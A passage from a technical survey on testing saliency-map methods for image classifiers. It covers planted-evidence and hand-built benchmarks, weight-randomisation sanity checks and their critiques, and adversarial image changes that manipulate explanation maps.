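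HiResCAM gets a perfect score of zero because the gradient is zero throughout the bottom nine rows of cells. Those rows cover 61% of the picture once enlarged, so besides the unseen strip, HiResCAM blanks an area the network can see that makes up 37% of the picture. The enlargement causes this error by treating each cell as if it responded only to the pixels directly beneath it. The test doesn't detect the error because it checks only the unseen strip, so a map that marked the same spot at the top of every picture would also get a perfect score.

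### Grids of disconnected pictures

A related test arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. The evaluator requests a map for one class and measures what share of the map's positive scores falls on the matching photograph. A uniform map gets 25%. But the right answer isn't certain, because the network processes the whole grid. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, features in one may raise the network's score for the other breed.

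Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, remove this uncertainty in their version, DiFull, by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own classifier output. Any score outside the matching photograph is then definitely wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to test whether a method marks the class wherever it appears.

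Grad-CAM marked both copies. It has only one weight per feature map, so it can't separate the copy that affects the output from the one that doesn't. RISE located the right photograph in about half of the grids and gave noisy maps for the rest. It gives credit to a disconnected pixel whenever its random masks leave that pixel visible together with pixels that affect the output.

Input gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients performed almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. This result is weak evidence of their quality. On the ordinary grid, their pixel-level maps were nearly as likely to place positive scores outside the correct photograph as inside it.

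Part of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid comes from the layer where it is usually applied. It explains only the last part of the network, while the pixel-level methods have to explain all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the last convolutional layer too, both located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients also helped, and with a wide enough blur they did better than Grad-CAM on VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. The test suits blurred maps because it can check only whether the scores fall in the right quarter of the grid, not whether they are correct within that quarter.

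### Planting evidence that the network has to use

To check whether a map marks what it should, researchers can plant evidence in the training pictures, but the network may not use all of it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A map that left the centre blank would have been correct, but it would have failed a comparison with the planted objects.

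Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar flaw in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the class. A network trained on these pictures could recognise the classes from the animals alone, yet the dataset's creators expected correct maps to highlight only the background.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this by destroying the other evidence first:

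1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a new label at random.
2. Alter part of every picture that has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or changing its brightness.
3. Train a network on the result and keep it only if its test accuracy is above 95%.
4. Measure the share of the map's scores that falls in the altered area $A$:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \frac{\sum_{i\in A}|M_i|}{\sum_i |M_i|}$$

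The birds no longer carry information about the labels, so a network that ignored the alteration would have practically no chance of reaching 95% accuracy on the 200 test pictures. The area $A$ must include every place where an alteration could appear, even in pictures without one, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other class.

Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 reached the required accuracy. None of the five saliency methods consistently put nearly all of its scores in the right area. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's average effect over many combinations of visible regions. On average, it put 69% of its scores in the right areas, which covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map. The maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. People most need help finding faint artefacts, but SHAP did worse on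 faint watermarks than on conspicuous ones.

Requiring a share close to 100% is rather strict. Suppose a watermark covers 1% of the picture and gets a score of 1 at every pixel, while the other pixels each get 0.02. Anyone looking at this map would see the watermark immediately, but its share is only 34%, because the low scores add up over a large area. A network may also detect a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case the surroundings should get some of the score.

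In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the birds keep some of their value as evidence. Each picture kept its original label with probability $r$, so a network using only the bird could reach an accuracy of at most $r$. A perfect network gains 0.5 over guessing. If it receives the alteration before the bird, the alteration accounts for the whole gain of 0.5. If it receives the alteration after the bird, the gain is at least $1-r$. Averaging the two orders and dividing by the total gain gives the alteration's fair share of the credit:

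$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.5 + (1-r)\big)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the credit at $r = 0.8$. Many maps gave it less, including SHAP maps for alterations other than watermarks. SHAP divides up the output for one picture, while this calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, so the result doesn't directly contradict SHAP's theory.

### Setting the weights by hand

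Zhang and colleagues go further and write the network's weights themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of several predetermined colours and uses the count of each colour as its logit. It recognises a colour with ordinary ReLU units. For whole numbers, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ leaves a detector for the exact value $N$, and combining three of these detects one combination of red, green and blue. Every pixel of a counted colour matters equally, so the correct map follows from the design.

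On this network, whether Integrated Gradients passed the test depended on its baseline. It passed with the true background colour, a dark grey with the value 20 in all three colour channels, but failed with black, although the two colours look almost the same. With a black baseline, the background pixels differ from the baseline and can receive nonzero scores. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that raise the class score, after the researchers blurred the correct map to match Grad-CAM's coarse resolution.

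According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), other researchers replace the neural network with hand-written rules or formulas based on image features such as the area of a region. This makes the right answer certain, but rules and formulas have no feature maps, so they can't be used to test CAM methods.

### Checking the removal tests themselves

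Researchers can also use a known answer to check whether removal tests rank saliency methods correctly. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of their colour counter, in which any unfamiliar colour activates extra channels that disrupt the count. This imitates a trained network's unpredictable response to strange inputs. They compared the ranking from each removal test with the ranking from the correct maps. The disruption lowered the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion. The near-zero correlation for insertion is direct evidence that unfamiliar replacement pixels can make a removal test unreliable.

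Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, run a similar check on trained networks. They place circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the networks reach about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so the evidence must come from the shapes. The correct map marks every pixel of the shape. This is a little too broad, since a network might recognise a square from its corners alone.

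Of the evaluation scores they compared, average drop agreed least with the correct maps. ADCC, the composite score meant to repair it, is also flawed, since a map with 0.5 at every pixel except two scored about as well as real methods on ImageNet. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore propose ARCC, which replaces the average drop inside ADCC with ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps by interpolation. On the shapes, ARCC agreed best with the correct maps. This may be partly because ARCC gives higher scores to small maps and many of the shapes are small. On a dataset of artificial birds, ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone.

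### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because a computer draws the birds, the researchers can remove a wing without leaving a grey hole. They also include birds with missing parts in the training pictures, so a bird without a wing is familiar to the network.

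They don't assume that the network uses every part. They remove one part at a time, record how far the class logit falls, and compare these drops with the total map score inside each part:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the Spearman correlation over the five parts of bird $n$, so a random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Other measures check whether the important parts alone preserve the prediction, whether the map wrongly marks background objects, and whether it changes appropriately when the evaluator asks about another species.

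Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Integrated Gradients had the best average score among the methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss important parts, probably because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when they found the right ones.

Flaws in the maps may not fully explain the weak rankings. A unique beak and a unique tail, for instance, may be interchangeable as evidence, like the two identical patches in the earlier example. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats the parts as if each contributed separately, and suggest that one number per region may be too simple to describe the network.

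### What people conclude from the maps

People usually read a saliency map by eye, so a map could contain the right information and still mislead them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested this with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in others some or all of the correct captions were replaced with random ones. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions and concluded that it relied mainly on the picture if it still did well.

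Fifty people looked at Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad maps from two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other didn't.

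The right answer in this experiment is known only approximately. Good accuracy without captions shows that the picture was enough, but the network may still have used the caption when there was one. The result also depends on how the researchers displayed the maps. Even so, a near-chance score is poor for a task as simple as choosing between a word and the rest of a picture.

Draelos and Carin asked people to compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on a network for which HiResCAM is provably exact. For most classes, people more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with outlines of the objects. Ranking the methods by human preference or by overlap with object outlines would therefore have put the less accurate one first.

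### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

Grad-CAM's mistake in the two-cell example depends on the network's final layers. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each feature map into a single number before the last layer. Every cell in a feature map then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. Draelos and Carin show that on these networks Grad-CAM produces the same map as HiResCAM when both use the last convolutional layer. To compare the two methods, they had to remove the averaging step from a ResNet and a DenseNet. The failure on the masked VGG16 is therefore a reason to distrust Grad-CAM on networks that treat positions differently, but not on a standard ResNet.

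HiResCAM's advantage is similarly limited. The proof doesn't cover the transformer in the breast MRI study described earlier, where HiResCAM had a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM.

Small changes to a network can alter the results. Blurring greatly improved gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which recentres activations around zero and so can scramble the signs of their contributions. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, the improvement disappeared. On the artificial birds, some methods also ranked differently from one network to another.

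A failure on a purpose-built test is more informative than a success, because one clear failure refutes the claim that a method works on any network of a given type, while a success may depend on features of the test that ordinary networks lack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-written network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. Hesse and colleagues argue that their findings seem to apply to real pictures because several match earlier results. But those earlier results mostly come from tests without a known answer, so the agreement is only modest support.

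Zhou and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap with what they call a dry run. Before using a saliency method to look for shortcuts in a network that reads X-rays, for example, developers should train the same type of network on the same pictures so that it has to rely on a planted mark, then check whether the method finds the mark. The dry run is still likely to be easier than the real task, because with random labels the network can rely only on the mark, whereas a real network may combine a faint shortcut with genuine signs of disease.

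## Randomising the network's weights

Testing with a planted mark requires a new dataset and a new training run. An easier test works on any trained network. It randomises the weights, which destroys what the network has learned, and checks whether the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't show what the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the weight randomisation test:

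1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the logits, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same picture and measure its similarity to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until the whole network is random.

In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They measured similarity by SSIM, by rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, and by comparing the directions of edges in the two maps. To see what counts as a low value, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs, and the average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

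### Which methods passed

For photographs, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 steps. The paper also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing).

| Method | Effect of randomising from the top down | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Pass |
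| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, visible structure stays | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it fails the randomisation test, as guided backpropagation does. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's bone age from X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map looked practically the same after the researchers randomised all the network's weights.

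These results probably overstate the failure, because a bug in the code kept the guided backpropagation maps identical for early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but guided backpropagation also failed in their own tests. Its maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, and SSIM remained close to 1 even after they randomised some convolutional layers.

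The result is mixed because both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that this multiplication carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. For example, the background of an MNIST digit has the value zero, so it scores zero even if the gradient is random. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several randomisation steps, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

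Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve was among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, possibly in part because its maps are coarse and smooth.

### Why an edge detector fails

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using only the image, so randomising the network's weights can't affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues included one because its output looks much like a saliency map. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most closely.

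Saliency maps of untrained networks can show edges too. Suppose a network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In an area of even brightness, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore outlines objects even if the filter's weights are random.

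Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that edges also stand out to people. Maps that highlight edges therefore tend to match what viewers expect, whether or not the maps reflect the network.

### Shuffling the training labels

The companion test randomises the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training pictures and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the pictures and did no better than chance on new ones. If their maps match those of normally trained networks, the saliency method isn't sensitive to the relationship between pictures and labels.

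The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still had positive scores on most of the digit. The scores in the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see.

An advantage of this test is that both networks have learned something, whereas nobody would use a network with random weights. But similar maps aren't necessarily wrong here either, because a network that memorises a digit on a blank background can use little besides the digit.

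### Why some methods ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues tested more methods that alter the backward pass, and nearly all of them failed. Their explanation is clearest for a version of LRP called the $z^+$ rule, which passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ that has no negative entries. If $v$ is the vector that selects the class, the map is

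$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v$$

They prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector $c$. The map then becomes

$$c\gamma^{\top} v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the class and the last layers can change the map's scale or sign but not its pattern.

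This can happen within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two units and the matrix

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts on the first unit, it becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. If it starts on the second unit, it becomes almost the same after three layers, (0.496, 0.504). Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the top right entry is −0.4, the two starting vectors stay at right angles through any number of layers.

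On VGG-16, the $z^+$ maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class over 200 pictures. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

The basic LRP formula keeps negative contributions and doesn't converge. In ReLU networks it gives the same map as gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference picture, was the only method with an altered backward pass that avoided the problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Without this mixing, it converged too.

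The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because setting negative gradients to zero makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues instead cite an earlier analysis, which found that guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input.

### When the task makes the maps similar

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail because of the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map highlights the digit, and the map of a random network may well do the same. To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, they average over several tasks:

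$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test uses only ordinary tasks, where the difference may be small even if the method works.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which digits were complete. In another, each picture joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed these tests.

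This shows that guided backpropagation depends on some of the weights, but not that it uses the last layers, because the random networks differed from the trained ones in every layer. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from a few examples. The task can't fully explain the original failure, since gradient maps did change on the same pictures.

### Noise that looks like sensitivity

One reason gradient maps change so much may be that they are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method that outputs fresh random noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Two unrelated maps have zero covariance, which reduces one factor of the SSIM formula to

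$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps. Since $C_2$ is small, the result is close to zero. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness.

Noise can also improve the score of a real method. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.8. Adding independent noise with the same variance as each map halves the correlation to 0.4, although the method is no more sensitive to the weights.

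They found the conflict this predicts on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the randomisation test. But when they replaced the top-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than the same three methods.

Removal tests have biases too, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is imperfect, so the conflict doesn't prove that the randomisation test is at fault. Their argument about noise is stronger because it doesn't rely on a removal test.

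The similarity measure can also make maps look more alike than they are. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps from a vision transformer before and after full randomisation. If two rankings were unrelated, about 10% of the top tenth of one would also appear in the top tenth of the other.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Shared top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 9.6% |
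| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 18.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 22.5% |

RISE's maps barely change in cosine similarity when the weights are randomised, but their top-ranked regions overlap with the original ones no more than chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high for any two nearly flat maps. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank their two pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. The comparison used only 28 samples, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

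In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the researchers randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the resulting SplitLRP saliency maps with the originals. The rank correlation was about 1.00, but the SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. The ranking had hardly changed, so the lower SSIM is poor evidence that SplitLRP uses those layers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

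### When similar maps are correct

Maps that are similar before and after randomisation can also be correct, because the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If a pixel does not affect the output of those layers, it cannot affect the layers above them, so a correct map leaves it blank both times.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives $m$ large activations and $n$ small ones, and every large one is at least $K$ times every small one. Its weights are random, with a normal distribution around zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

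$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right)$$

With $K = 5$ and equal numbers of each, this is about 6%. With nine times as many small activations, it is still only 17%.

Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 five times. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the area around a golf hole, while a lake and the grass stayed mostly blank.

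ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections copy activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34 left the logits strongly correlated with their original values. The LRP map also barely changed, as expected of a faithful map.

This argument is weaker for signed maps. If the last layer is random, a strong activation may count for or against the class, so the signs should change even if the locations don't. Integrated Gradients behaved this way. The argument no longer applies once every layer is random, so a map that is still nearly identical then has failed the test.

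Binder and colleagues suggest measuring changes only in pixels that the lower layers respond to, or leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They admit that such corrections depend on the type of network, so the test would become less general. They recommend using the original test only to check whether the weights have any effect on the map, not to rank methods.

### Repaired versions of the test

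Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the layers from the bottom up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that the trained features disappeared first. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after one layer was randomised, in both the bottom-up and top-down orders. But the maps changed more in the bottom-up order, including those of guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, which had hardly changed under top-down randomisation. The ranking of methods changed only slightly.

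To reduce the effect of noise, they averaged the maps of 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing them. This raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods most. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the differences. The averaging also changes what the test measures, because someone who uses a plain gradient map sees the noise, and the smoothed version is close to a different method, SmoothGrad.

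Their other version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map of the fully randomised network, the result is

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. If the scores are split equally between two bins at first and between four afterwards, the entropy doubles and $q = 1$. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex because a random network's output is less certain.

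This avoids the problem of layer order and needs only two maps per picture. However, entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If a map's high scores moved from a dog to the sky but the mix of scores stayed the same, the map would get zero. In some experiments LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly below random maps. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient-based methods.

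Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test's results should stay stable under small disturbances to the picture or network and change under severe ones. The entropy version was the most reliable in 9 of 16 settings and the smoothed version in the other 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy version averaged about 0.65 and the smoothed version about 0.62, only slightly better than the original test's 0.61.

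### What a pass shows

All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested reacted to randomisation to some degree, so all of them pass if the only requirement is that the map changes. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it is right. For example, a method could add up all the weights and use the total to decide where to draw a disc. Its maps would change with every randomisation and still be useless. Grad-CAM also passes, even though it can mark regions that the network can't use.

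Small changes can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces a version of gradient times input and LRP that passes because it compares the gradients of all the logits and sets some pixels to zero. These changes may improve the maps, but passing isn't evidence that they do. Sixt and colleagues examined other fixes that make LRP maps differ more between classes, and found that the relevance still converged in the earlier layers.

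Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. Failing a test is more informative than passing it, unless the task is one where any reasonable map would look the same. A signed map that stays nearly identical after every layer's weights have been randomised can't help anyone find out what the network has learned.

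## Changing the image to change the map

The weight randomisation test is used to find maps that stay the same when they should change, and input manipulation is used to find the opposite failure. An attacker tries to change the saliency map as much as possible by altering the picture, but keeps the alteration too small for people to notice or for the network's decision to change. If the attack works, two pictures that look identical and get the same label have very different maps.

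Deliberately changing an image to alter its saliency map is a worst-case test. A successful attack proves that a damaging change exists, but it doesn't show how often one would occur by accident. Average-case stability scores measure that frequency.

### Pushing the top-ranked pixels down

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the test. Let $I(x)$ be the map of picture $x$, scaled so that its scores sum to 1, and let $B$ be the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the original map. Their top-$k$ attack looks for a change $\delta$ that lowers the total score of those pixels:

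$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i\in B} I_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } \max_i|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ and the same predicted label}$$

It works as follows:

1. Calculate how each pixel value affects the total score of $B$.
2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers this total.
3. Cut back any change larger than $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat 300 times, and keep the picture with the lowest total among those that still get the original label.

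The first step needs the derivative of a map that is already a gradient. A ReLU consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero and gives the attack nothing to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore design the attack on a copy of the network that uses a rounded version of the ReLU, called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer this comes to a ReLU. They then test the altered picture on the original network.

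Another version of the attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and yet another raises the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the map for a trailer truck shifted to a cloud above the truck.

The tests covered input gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, using 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a small convolutional network called SqueezeNet. The top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks lowered rank correlation and top-1,000 intersection far more than random changes of the same size did, with little effect on the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

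Randomly moving each pixel value up or down by 8 (out of 255) also changed the maps a lot, leaving less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. But top-$k$ intersection drops even when a map shifts by one pixel, and the random changes hardly affected the maps' overall shape. The shift in the centre of mass, which the researchers found agreed best with how different two maps looked, separated the attacks from random noise more clearly.

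### Pulling the map towards a chosen target

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. Let $h$ be the saliency method, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the vector of all the network's outputs. Starting from the original picture $x$, they use gradient descent to find a picture $x'$ that minimises

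$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target. The second keeps the outputs for every class nearly constant, which is stricter than only keeping the predicted label the same. $\gamma$ sets their relative weight. Nothing in this objective limits how much the picture changes. The change presumably stays small because the search starts at the original picture and ends at a solution nearby.

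"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" (Dombrowski et al., 2019) altered 100 ImageNet photographs to change their saliency maps on VGG-16 for each of six methods: input gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. The target was usually the map of another photograph, so a picture of a dog could get the map of a cat. One target spelled out "this explanation was manipulated", and the text was legible in the new map.

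Every altered picture kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. The researchers measured similarity by SSIM, mean squared error and Pearson correlation, which compares scores instead of their ranks. On all three measures, the new maps closely matched their targets and the altered pictures closely matched the originals, though the paper plots these results without listing values. Attacks on gradient maps worked about equally well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

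The attack could manipulate even the maps from guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, the version of LRP used here, which hardly change when the network's upper layers are randomised. A map can therefore be very sensitive to the image even if it is insensitive to much of the network.

### Why a tiny change can turn the gradient

A linear network's gradient is the same for every image, so an attacker cannot manipulate it by changing the image. A real network's gradient varies between images and is always perpendicular to the surface of equal output, the set of images that get the same score. An attacker who moves an image along this surface keeps the score constant, but the gradient turns sharply where the surface bends sharply.

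This function of two inputs has such a surface:

$$f(x,y) = y + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

Its gradient is $(\cos 100x,\; 1)$. At $x=0$ it is $(1, 1)$, so the map rates the two inputs as equally important. Moving $x$ to $\pi/100$, or about 0.031, leaves the output unchanged because the sine is zero at both points. But the gradient becomes $(-1, 1)$, so the map's value for $x$ changes sign.

An unsigned map would not show this flip, because the map is (1, 1) both times. An attacker could instead stop halfway, at $x \approx 0.016$, and lower $y$ by 0.01 to keep the output constant. The gradient there is (0, 1), so $x$ disappears from the map.

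Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on such changes for networks with softplus units. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$ divided by its length, $\lambda_{\max}$ the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, and $d(p,p_0)$ the length of the shortest path between the two pictures that stays on the surface. Provided that the gradient doesn't come too close to zero,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0)$$

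In the sine example, the strongest curvature is 100 and the path is about 0.038 long, so the bound is 3.8, while the actual change is 1.4. Two vectors of length 1 cannot differ by more than 2, so the bound rules out no change here. A nearly flat surface therefore protects the map, but a highly curved one only makes an attack possible.

The bound requires a path of exactly constant output, whereas real attacks change the output a little. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, remove this requirement:

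$$\lVert \nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x')\rVert \le H^{*} L$$

Here $g$ is the score of the predicted class, $L$ is the length of any path between the two pictures, and $H^{*}$ is the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a straight line from $x=0$ to $x=\pi/100$, the bound is $100 \times 0.031 = 3.1$, and the gradient actually changes by 2.

ReLU networks are an extreme case. As Sarpong and Commey explain, their output is made of linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the boundary. For example, when there is no tunnel, the invented car classifier's logit is $10\max(L,R)$, where $L$ and $R$ stand for the left and right stretches of road. If $L$ falls from 1.00 to 0.99 and $R$ rises from 0.99 to 1.00, the logit is still 10, but the whole gradient moves from the left stretch to the right one.

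Ghorbani and colleagues add that pictures are vulnerable because they have so many pixels. They consider a score $S = q(w^{\top}x)$, where $q$ is a curved function and $w$ a vector of weights. Changing the picture by $\delta$ changes the gradient at each pixel by the fraction

$$\frac{w^{\top}\delta\; q''(w^{\top}x)}{q'(w^{\top}x)}$$

If an attacker shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^{\top}\delta$ equals $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. This is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ when $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ weights are equal. Many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large one, since $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, although the networks also differed.

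However, the fraction is the same for every pixel, so in this simple model the whole map gets stronger or weaker together. Scaling the scores to sum to 1 would remove the change. Rearranging a map takes at least two units with different weights, as in the road example. The argument explains why small changes can have large effects, but not why the highlighted region moves.

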